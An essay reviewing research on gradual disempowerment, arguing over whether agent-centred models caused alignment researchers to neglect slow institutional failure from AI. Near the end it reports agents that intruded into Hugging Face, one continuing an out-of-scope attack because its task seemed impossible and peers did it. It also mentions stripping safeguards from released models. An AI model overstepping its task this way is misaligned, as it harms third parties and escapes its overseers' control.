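In the cultural argument, ideas compete for human hosts. An idea that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. Ideas that spread through machines would not face this limit. The main example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and newspapers wrote about them. The text ended up in the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney is a poor example of culture that no longer needs humans, because people did most of the spreading out of fascination with it, and AI companies now usually adjust their products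 to suppress it.

The evidence about states is better. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues add the example of *rentier states*, whose governments live on outside income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. They can also use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, rich democracies might come to resemble rentier states.

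But oil states differ from other countries in much more than their revenue, and Kulveit and colleagues don't compare particular cases. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Since many of the countries that expect to profit from AI are also established democracies, Norway may be a closer precedent than a monarchy that found oil before it had a parliament. Even so, Norway doesn't show what happens when a government stops needing its citizens, because Norwegians went on working and paying taxes.

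Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry to show that harm can spread between institutions. For decades, the industry used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. This is a fair example of economic power corrupting politics and culture, but many governments later taxed tobacco heavily and banned its advertising. Their argument about remedies is more original. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money to people who have lost their jobs. These people can eat, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them, so the economic remedy has made it much more important that the state stays benevolent.

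### Collapse by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. Institutions break down in her account, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that might keep running smoothly without people.

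Her method is *systems analysis*, which maps the parts of a system and the links between them. The analyst traces how a disturbance starts, spreads, grows and tips the whole system into a different state. She applies it to the economy, politics and the military, and illustrates it with a story set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

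In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Propaganda has left people unable to agree on basic facts. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too distracted and distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

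The numbers are part of the story, not estimates. Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. Her example is Covid-19, which disrupted the world within months. But the world economy was growing again the following year, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they become permanent. She proposes simulations and monitoring as next steps.

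Kasirzadeh also suggests that researchers came to treat existential risks and social harms as separate subjects because discussions of decisive risk have historically centred on models of an agent and its environment, while the study of social harms covered a wider range of technology. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue for considering more of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

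### The missing opposition

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences critiques both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He credits them with bringing the economy, politics and culture into the study of AI risk, but he thinks they remain close to *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In a weaker version of this view, society influences technology, but technical progress is still the main force.

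Jedlička's most specific charge is that both accounts use only positive feedback, which strengthens a change, as when a company uses its profits to buy political influence and then makes more profit. He says they leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as when layoffs lead voters to elect a government that restricts automation. People therefore appear as onlookers while society slides towards disaster, although disruptive technology has often provoked organized resistance. He attributes this partly to the systems approach, which sociologists such as C. Wright Mills criticized in the 1950s for neglecting conflict.

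He would add several *social mechanisms*, meaning recurring causal processes by which actors and institutions produce a social outcome.

| Mechanism | Example | Possible effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Depositors who believe a false rumour ruin a sound bank | The public blames AI for layoffs that had other causes |
| Mobilization and countermobilization | English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–12 | People who lose work organize against those who live off AI |
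| Path dependence | The Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict over the width of British railway tracks | Early choices about training or open release persist in later systems |
| Differences between political systems | The EU, China and the United States regulate AI differently | AI spreads at different speeds, with different results |
| Attachment and reactance | Children in an experiment bonded with robots within days | Some people defend their AI companions, while others rebel against systems that limit their freedom |

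*Reactance* is the urge to regain a threatened freedom. It could lead one person to campaign against AI while attachment leads another to defend it. Jedlička imagines two political blocs forming, "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". He sees early signs of opposition in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. He adds that many of those whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize more effectively than earlier displaced workers.

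### Social singularity

Jedlička thinks the great social upheaval that writers on AI usually expect after a technological singularity could come before it. He uses *social singularity* to mean the point at which people's responses to an expected singularity become strong enough to redirect how others develop, use or govern AI, even if superhuman AI does not exist yet. In Merton's example, a rumour that a bank was failing caused it to fail. A prediction of superhuman AI might instead prevent its own fulfilment by frightening people into stopping the research. It could also help bring superhuman AI about, if governments that think it is inevitable race to build it first.

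Jedlička accepts that nobody can predict when this would happen, and cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds, which gives one reason. A riot can spread through a crowd the way departures spread along Schelling's street, and one slightly more cautious person near the start can be enough to stop it. Two countries with almost identical grievances could therefore have very different political futures.

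This makes the idea hard to test. Ten calm years would not count against it, because Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest breaks out. A failed revolt would also be consistent with it. He says his mechanisms are meant to widen the range of futures people consider and don't form a complete predictive model. That is reasonable, but he also claims that the gradual accounts are unlikely to come true as written. To support this claim, he would need to know how often resistance has changed the course of a technology, but he mostly lists cases in which people resisted.

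### Do the two accounts leave out resistance?

The charge about feedback is too strong when applied to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument depends on negative feedback. They say that strikes, boycotts, elections and the threat of revolution restrain institutions today, and that public disapproval can leave an industry unable to recruit talented people. They then explain why they expect each kind of opposition to weaken.

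| Form of opposition | Why it may weaken |
|---|---|
| Strikes and boycotts | AI can replace the strikers, and consumers have less money to withhold |
| Protest and revolution | Governments can predict unrest, and automated forces need no human soldiers who might refuse orders |
| Regulation | Companies lobby against costly rules or evade them, and countries with strict rules fall behind |
| Redistribution | People come to depend on the state |
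| Social norms | AI increasingly shapes the culture that norms come from |

Jedlička partly acknowledges this. He notes that "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that automated security forces will prevent a revolution, but he thinks it treats conflict only in passing. He also says it ignores interpretation, which isn't quite right, because it describes an expectation that is partly self-fulfilling. People stop training for a job because they expect AI to take it, and employers then turn to AI because nobody has the training.

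A narrower version of his criticism holds up. Kulveit and colleagues consider the forms of opposition mostly one at a time and explain why each might fail without describing anyone who tries it. The largest gap in their account is timing. Workers lose their power to strike only after AI can replace them, but they may see the danger years earlier, while employers still need them. Whether they use those years to win lasting protections depends on unions, parties and courts, which differ from country to country.

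The charge fits Kasirzadeh better. Her graph includes temporary recoveries, and a footnote mentions negative feedback that may eventually fail to contain the damage. But when people in her story resist, they mostly make things worse. When citizens object to surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and rioters deepen the crisis after the blackout. A universal basic income falls short because of political constraints and companies' resistance to the necessary taxes. A political sociologist would want to know who fought over those taxes and why the companies won, but the story covers the dispute in one sentence.

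### Can opposition survive competition?

The best reply to Jedlička is that people may resist and still lose. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually give way to those who don't. They cite Allan Dafoe, the co-author of the argument about structural risk, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition can constrain the overall result even when everyone can ignore it for a while. They also cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between states, in which "what is effective becomes mandatory". This reply doesn't assume that technology has a momentum of its own, since it relies on competition, which is a social mechanism by Jedlička's definition.

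His own historical cases support the reply. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the machines stayed in use. The Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably say that the writers' power came from being needed, in which case it will shrink as AI gets better at writing scripts.

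Differences between political systems may also weaken opposition. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its tradition of social protection, might absorb job losses better than the United States. But if only Europe holds back, it puts itself at a disadvantage. An agreement binding all the main rivals would remove that disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, so they say their remedies depend on international coordination. Opposition would therefore have to succeed in several powerful countries at roughly the same time.

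A lot also depends on how much restraint slows growth, as in the dispute between Critch and Christiano. Researchers could estimate this by comparing companies or regions that require human approval for important decisions with similar ones that don't. If restraint slowed growth only slightly, that would support Jedlička's case, although even a small disadvantage could be dangerous if it decided a war.

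Researchers could also follow labour agreements like the writers' through several renewals. If protections disappear soon after employers become able to do without the workers, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If protections last because of laws, public sympathy or the workers' loyalty to one another, that would show that people can keep some power after they stop being needed. Resource-rich states offer a similar test, provided that researchers compare the same country before and after its income changed.

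Kulveit and colleagues propose some measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. These would help researchers see whether people were losing influence. To find out whether anyone had tried to stop this loss, researchers would also need a record of failed campaigns.

### A political mechanism in equations

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to add the politics missing from the theory of gradual disempowerment. It considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. *Policy myopia* is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting larger dangers that nobody can see yet.

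Sahoo describes three steps. First, AI systems that compete for attention fill the news with emergencies, so governments spend their time and money on those. Experts in prevention then leave or move to emergency work, and the government loses the ability to question what its AI systems recommend. Finally, the systems keep applying the values that someone gave them years earlier, even after people's values have changed.

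The core of the model is one equation for human capacity C, the ability of institutions to challenge and change the AI's recommendations:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions that people have delegated to AI. U is 1 in years when officials don't use their own judgement and 0 when they do. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, based on studies of outsourcing and of skills that fade without practice. With complete delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17 percent a year, which leaves about 6 percent of it after 15 years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards such as formal channels for challenging decisions.

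The equation has no term that can raise capacity, which stays level if nobody delegates anything and officials keep practising, and otherwise falls. This form guarantees a point of no return whenever delegation continues, yet Sahoo treats the existence of one under slow, medium and fast rates of decline as a robust finding. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, which the equation as printed cannot produce.

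Negative feedback would change the result. If hiring and training restored 17 percent of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at half its original level, even with complete delegation and no practice. Whether a government would pay for that training depends on voters, civil servants and the companies that sell the AI, but the model includes none of them. Sahoo acknowledges leaving out revolutions, sudden regime changes and people who stir up outrage on purpose. One of the proposed reforms, a constitutionally protected budget for prevention, would need a political movement strong enough to obtain it.

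The historical test is also weak. By Sahoo's figures, American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so the percentages must refer to some much smaller total. Even if the dollar figures are right, they don't show that agencies lost expertise. Congress put legal caps on much of the budget in 2011, which could explain part of the fall.

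### Social theory without social research

Sahoo's equation has no optimizer or individual decision-makers. It is a structural explanation in mathematical form, like explaining a fall in crime by a smaller share of young men in the population. Kulveit and colleagues explain the loss of human influence in prose, through institutions and power, so their explanation is sociological in content. They draw on sociologists and political scientists, including Michael Lipsky, who studied the discretion of frontline officials, and Tilly.

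Yet the central steps of their argument are about incentives. The government that weighs the downsides of a crackdown reasons much as Diamond and Dybvig's depositors do, and an economist could easily turn the example into an agent-centric formal model. These researchers changed their subject when they dropped the single optimizer, but they didn't go on to interview officials, search archives or compare similar organizations. Kulveit and colleagues say that work on the problem will probably need sociology and anthropology, among other fields. Jedlička uses a richer set of sociological concepts, but he too relies on analogy and other people's studies to apply them to AI.

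Researchers could study some of this disagreement now. A researcher could spend a year in two welfare offices that use the same AI system to recommend who should receive benefits. Staff in one office would have to write down their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, while staff in the other would not. The researcher would record who overrules the system, how supervisors react and what happens after an applicant appeals. If staff in both offices gradually stopped disagreeing with the system, and appeals changed nothing, that would fit the fears of Kulveit and colleagues. If a union or a court forced the offices to restore human judgement, the researcher would have found the negative feedback that Jedlička expects, and could find out what that required.

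## Did the preference for agent models cause the neglect of slow institutional failure?

A critic who blames agent models for the neglect of slow institutional failure could be making any of three claims:

- people who thought in terms of agents couldn't state the problem
- they stated it but had no tools for studying it
- they stated it, could have studied it, and mostly worked on something else

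The preference for agent models was a real obstacle if researchers couldn't state or study the problem of slow institutional failure. But they may simply have worked on something else, in which case the preference is only one of several possible reasons for the neglect.

### Who described the problem, and when?

By 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had mathematically modeled a reckless race between AI teams. A year later, Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", an essay about competition that destroys things all the competitors value. He uses Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a metaphor for the failure to coordinate. EA Crux Project's *Multipolar Trap* credits Alexander with bringing the idea to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, from which many alignment researchers came.

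In 2016 the economist Robin Hanson predicted a fast-growing economy dominated by *emulations*, software copies of human brains. Not everyone who described such a future objected to it. *Utopia in the Fog*, an essay that argues for analysing worlds with many agents, considers Hanson's future broadly good if emulations are conscious and the outcome is judged by roughly utilitarian values.

| Year | Writer | What happens | Means of description |
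|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Alexander | Competitors destroy what they all value | Game theory in prose |
| 2016 | Hanson | Emulations dominate the economy | Economics |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky, in *Inadequate Equilibria* | Societies get stuck with bad arrangements | Economics |
| 2019 | Christiano | Measurable goals displace what people wanted | Stories |
| 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | The situation is dangerous whoever is in it | Political science |
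| 2021 | Critch | Competition removes people from control | Stories |
| 2024 | Kasirzadeh | Small disruptions add up to a collapse | Systems analysis |
| 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Incentives and history |

This sequence shows that the field could state the problem. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did as much as anyone to establish the agent-centred view of AI, and both wrote about outcomes that nobody wanted. The language of agents even helped, since it makes a race or a bad equilibrium easy to describe.

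The preference for agent models may still have delayed work on some kinds of slow institutional failure. The early statements of the problem are mostly about competition, which game theory handles well, while the fullest account of how states and cultures might stop needing people came only in 2025. But researchers in any field tend to start with whatever is easiest to state, so the order alone doesn't show that agent models caused the delay.

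### How likely did researchers think it was?

Perhaps researchers knew about slow failure and thought it unlikely. The organizers of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to give the probability of each of five causes:

- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to take over the world
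- many AI systems that seek influence and later fail catastrophically
- AI systems that pursue measurable goals until people lose some influence over the future, as in Christiano's slow story
- a war that AI makes possible or worse
- deliberate misuse

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent. Respondents thus thought slow failure was about as likely as a takeover by one machine, but the organizers judged that the takeover had received far more scrutiny than the other four. This fits the claim that researchers had stated the problem of slow failure but not worked on it.

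It doesn't follow that researchers passed over slow failure because it has no culprit. Misuse and failures caused by influence-seeking machines both have obvious culprits, but they had received less scrutiny too. A critic could answer that only the hostile machine fits a single-agent model, but it was also the subject of a famous book, while most of the alternatives existed only as blog posts and had become prominent within the previous four years or so.

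Time in the field didn't seem to strengthen belief in the hostile machine, as 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate of it since their first year. But all these answers are rough. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for each of the five causes at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more.

### Could they have studied it?

Economists have since used models of individual choices to make progress on the problem. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* traces the one graph in *Gradual Disempowerment* to a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Suh. In that model, if the complexity of useful tasks is limited, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse as a share of income. If there is no limit, people keep their share, at least at first.

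Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a situation close to that of Critch's boards, which stopped checking their automated executives. The cost of having an AI do a task falls as computing improves, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time. The dangerous tasks are those cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company that bears only part of the damage may profit from using unchecked results, like the hypothetical laboratory that kept shortening its tests.

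In the model by Catalini and his co-authors, this gets worse over time. Companies that automate junior work stop training the people who would later be able to check the machines. Senior experts also record what they know, and those records become training data for the machines that replace them. The economy can end up with high measured output and little human control, so the model represents a diffuse failure mathematically.

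Alignment researchers could have built such models, as Armstrong and colleagues had shown. They were much less prepared to study how real boards and ministries behave, which takes interviews, archives or observation. By 2025 the field had largely replaced its proofs about agents with machine-learning experiments, but these can't substitute for fieldwork either. The tools claim is therefore partly right, since researchers lacked training in social research, but this doesn't show that decision theory hindered the study of institutions.

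### What happened when people heard the argument?

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described about a year and a half of reactions to its argument. He calls one common reaction a *shell game*. When he explained how automation could weaken workers, people said the state would redistribute the money. When he explained why the state might stop responding to citizens, they said culture and democratic institutions would prevent it. When he explained how culture might change, they suggested a solution from the economy or the government. Each answer is reasonable, but all three systems would need people less at the same time. He noticed this reaction most among specialists in one of the three.

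Kulveit calls another reaction a *flinch*. Intelligent listeners followed the argument and then switched to a more familiar question, such as whether machines could really outcompete people at giving massages. Others decided that he was retelling Christiano's story about influence-seeking machines. Their response is some of the best evidence for the modelling explanation, because they turned a failure without a culprit into a story about agents with goals.

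Readers similarly misread another essay, *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI*, which argues that AI able to replace workers will reduce society's incentive to care about people. Its author later added a note because many readers thought the main concern was inequality or that "capital" meant only money. Inequality has little to do with decision theory. These readers seem to have gone back to whatever subject they already knew.

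Kulveit calls his account subjective and admits at the end that he doesn't really know what is going on. He was also defending his own paper, and someone who has considered an argument and rejected it can look like someone who is avoiding it. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by having decision theorists, economists and sociologists read the argument and restate it, then checking whether each group misstates it in ways that fit its own models.

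An alignment researcher who commented on Kulveit's account reported an impulse to dismiss gradual disempowerment in order to justify continuing technical work. The researcher found arguments of this kind important and didn't know how to refute them, but had plenty of ideas for technical alignment and no idea what to do about gradual disempowerment. The researcher continued the technical work because it was going well, and suggested that others consider working on the problem. One comment can't show how common this impulse was, but it describes a problem with no obvious next step, which could put off even someone who had never studied decision theory.

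### The case for working on alignment first

Some researchers considered the matter and decided that one more researcher would do more good working on single-single alignment. In a November 2020 comparison of research areas, Critch judged that several popular ones, including work on learning people's preferences, did little to prevent human extinction. Christiano disagreed. He thought progress on alignment would make companies more likely to use well-aligned systems and would reduce the competitive advantage of less aligned ones. Rohin Shah also guessed that technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment.

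Christiano's reasons don't look like those of a formal modeller who overlooked institutions. He expected coordination among reasonably well-aligned machines to resemble coordination among people, so he thought research on how existing institutions cooperate was generally worth more than technical work on groups of learning machines. Critch, who complained about the neglect, asked for more of the technical work.

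More recently, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considered the problem and gave it a lower priority. It treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way to look at misalignment and the concentration of power, but not as an important separate risk. Its author had not heard a version of the scenario that does not rely on misalignment, leaves all humans without power, and is about as plausible as an AI-assisted coup.

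This explanation would gain support if researchers had compared the two areas in writing before choosing one, and had switched when their estimates changed. Shah's own remarks suggest that it can't explain much. He thought that, for any one person, the choice of area mattered less than which one interested them more. A difference that small wouldn't justify the split Critch describes, in which almost everyone who worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation.

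### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

Other researchers expected aligned AI to handle the remaining problems. Carl Shulman was sceptical of technical research on groups of AI systems partly because he thought aligned systems could do that research themselves once they were smart enough. Alignment researchers often told Kulveit that future aligned AIs would solve gradual disempowerment, or else everyone was doomed anyway.

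Kulveit replies that somebody has to own the aligned AI. On the current path, its principal would probably be a powerful company or a government, and weaker AI systems would already have reduced that institution's need for people. By the time the aligned AI arrived, the institution might no longer have a reason to use it on everyone's behalf. Shulman's view is not a reason to ignore institutions today either, because he thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans developing AI.

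If researchers neglected slow institutional failure because they expected AI to go from human level to vastly superhuman within months, those who expect the change to take decades would work on institutions more. A survey could measure how fast researchers expect the change to be and whether they work on institutions. It would also help to know whether people changed topics after they changed their minds about the speed.

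### Skills, careers and money

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, offered a simpler explanation in a 2025 essay. He argued that the community looked for technical problems to solve because it has always consisted overwhelmingly of people trained on well-defined technical problems. One reader, who clearly understood institutions, replied that they agreed with Casper's view of the risks and gave almost all their donations to AI governance, but worked on technical safety because it was what they were best at.

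Employers may also have discouraged the subject. Kulveit thinks it isn't in an AI company's interest for its researchers to engage deeply with gradual disempowerment, because the companies' plans concern technical dangers, which they have some influence over. Casper, who is harsher, points out that if the danger is an unaligned machine, the remedy is for the companies to build an aligned one, which could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic governments.

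If skills and money explain the neglect, people with the same beliefs but different training should choose different topics, and new funding should attract people to institutional work even if theory doesn't change. The rapid growth of governance staff since 2022 fits this explanation, although few of them do sociological research. The low priority of governance among corporate researchers also fits, since most of them write no proofs about agents.

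The preference for agent models may still have contributed to the neglect earlier, by influencing who joined the field. A field that presents its problem as mathematics will attract mathematicians, who will then look for mathematical problems to work on. Someone could test this by comparing researchers who entered through decision theory with equally technical researchers who entered through machine learning. If the first group were more likely to avoid studying institutions, agent models probably contributed to the neglect.

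### Keeping out of politics

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Politics Is the Mind-Killer" advised people writing about rationality to avoid examples from current politics, because readers would defend their side instead of thinking. This advice was present as LessWrong developed, and it could have discouraged research on lobbying, elections and particular companies.

The advice didn't stop people from discussing institutions in general. Critch's 2020 comparison of research areas scored 204 points on the forum and his 2021 post on robust agent-agnostic processes scored 271, both high scores. But the advice may have affected how people wrote. Moloch is a metaphor, and the companies in the Production Web have no names or political allies. A writer can discuss competition this way without offending anybody, but can't explain why a particular law failed.

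To support this explanation, someone would need to show that posts about named companies and parties were treated worse than equally good posts about competition in general. Interviews with writers about what they left out would also help. No one seems to have made that comparison or conducted those interviews.

### Is any technical work safe on its own?

Critch suggested a related motive in 2024. Researchers who want to help humanity would like a field that is certain to help, so they don't have to worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He argued that no field, including technical alignment, is certain to help. An obedient AI will also obey someone who wants help building a dangerous one. Tools for understanding how a model works can help companies develop the next model faster. Researchers therefore need an explicit model of who will use their ideas and how.

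In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) uses the term "ditch of danger" for one way that progress in alignment could backfire. Companies have little reason to release a badly aligned system, but a better aligned one is useful enough to release while still untrustworthy. The company that profits from the release bears only a small part of the risk, and the rest falls on everyone else.

| Chance of disaster per use | Uses | Expected disasters |
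|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 |

The numbers in the table are invented, but they show why partial progress can be worse than none, and why further progress can then make things better. Whether further progress helps depends on how quickly companies release their systems, which is a question about markets and regulation.

One critic of Critch's argument replied that research on obedience could still help on average, even if it speeds up AI development. That would be true if a machine with badly specified goals is much more dangerous than an obedient machine controlled by the wrong people. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants alignment research to stop, but Critch didn't want that. The objection relies on a social model too, because a researcher has to estimate who will control the machine to compare the two dangers.

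Another commenter suggested that some technical work is clearly good, such as demonstrations that people can strip the safeguards from a published model. Someone replied that these demonstrations help because the results are public. A company that kept the results private could use them to get around the safeguards. The exchange supports Critch, since the technique is the same in both cases.

### Should safety be an institutional problem?

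Casper's 2025 essay goes further than Critch. It argues that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe comes from the wider system and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want, whether that is producing electricity or destroying cities, so the remaining danger of nuclear war comes from institutions. He would make government expertise, transparency and disaster preparation the field's main priorities.

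Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, objected that hardly anyone in the field believes alignment is enough. He pointed out that MIRI had moved from technical alignment to governance, and he guessed that the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours steered about as many people into governance and outreach as into technical work. Casper replied that large parts of the community *act* as if alignment were enough. Byrnes answered that this is circular if "the community" means the people whose job is technical alignment. The 2025 staff count, in which 44 percent of the field was non-technical, supports Byrnes.

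He also argued that alignment is necessary. Laboratories sometimes study dangerous viruses without adequate protection, but inventing better protection is still worthwhile. Some people should invent it while others persuade laboratories to use it. Casper agreed that such technology is good to have, but thought researchers were more likely than not already good enough at alignment.

That looks less plausible after the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that METR called it a misalignment incident. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but continued, giving the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". The first reason is a problem with the agent, and the second suggests that the group mattered too. Großmann's proposal is easier to defend than Casper's. He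 thinks technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, because even well-aligned systems can cause harm together.

A different objection to Casper is that smarter machines will make today's institutional problems obsolete. The commenter who raised it expected a critical period of a few decades at most, after which greater intelligence would solve most coordination failures. Intelligence would help people design agreements and detect cheating. But the boards in the check-in game understood their situation perfectly and still ended up worse off. They needed a way to hold each other to an agreement, and a board that expects to win the race might refuse to be bound, however intelligent it is.

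### Economists and sociologists were slow too

If agent models caused the neglect, scholars who don't use them should have paid more attention to slow institutional failure. Sociologists had studied organizations, power and technology for decades, yet few seem to have written about how institutions might stop needing people. Jedlička published his sociological critique in August 2026, more than a year after *Gradual Disempowerment*, and he works at an institute of philosophy. Economists are a less useful comparison because they also use agent-centric models. But their models usually have many agents, and they too had mostly ignored the problem.

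Sociologists and economists also neglected slow institutional failure from AI, which is a real difficulty for the critics but doesn't refute them. In 2014 most people in those fields had no reason to expect that machines would soon be able to do nearly all human work, so they had no reason to study the effects. Alignment researchers did expect it, so their neglect could have had a different cause.

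What scholars did after they began to take advanced AI seriously is more informative. In a 2026 essay, *Post-AGI Economics as if Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit argues that economists often keep assumptions that only make sense in a human economy, such as that people are the only consumers, that human preferences are fairly stable, and that someone will enforce property rights. If AI systems own capital, influence what people want or control the police, a model with these assumptions can be mathematically correct and still useless.

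His example is *comparative advantage*, the principle that people can still find work when someone else does everything better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because she earns no legal fees while she types. But an AI can start another copy of itself. If a copy costs 10 cents an hour and does the same work, the principle still holds, but the secretary can't charge much more than 10 cents an hour, which isn't enough to live on.

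An economist replied to the essay that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. Economists therefore had their own modelling habit that drew attention away from the loss of human influence, though it did not involve a single hostile optimizer. This supports a general form of the critics' argument, that people study whatever their models describe well, but it is weaker support for the view that alignment research had an unusual problem.

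### Are there really fewer than ten economists?

Kulveit guessed in 2025 that fewer than ten economists were taking gradual disempowerment seriously. In 2026 he still wished that more than five to ten economists were working seriously on the economy after AGI. He gave no list, and there doesn't appear to be an independent count.

The estimate now looks too low as a count of economists who study AGI. Restrepo (2025) wrote his chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume on the economics of transformative AI. He concludes that wages will approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and that labour's share of national income will approach zero. This is close to Kulveit's point about the secretary, and Restrepo reached it with standard economic tools. Korinek, whom Kulveit names as an exception to his criticism, has lectured on *The Economics of Transformative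 AI* at a workshop about life after AGI. Restrepo, Korinek, Suh, Catalini, Hui and Wu make six researchers, and the other contributors to the volume would very probably bring the total past ten.

Far fewer of them study Kulveit's main worry. Restrepo's chapter concerns growth and wages, and a reader could accept all of it without asking whether a government that no longer taxes wages would still listen to its citizens. Catalini and his co-authors come closer, because they model people losing control over what machines produce.

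*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) does take up the political question, arguing that governments should tax AI use before they lose their incentive to help citizens, because afterwards they would have little reason to introduce the tax. But in comparing this situation with oil states, it carelessly claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in politics, which is closer to the milder version of gradual disempowerment.
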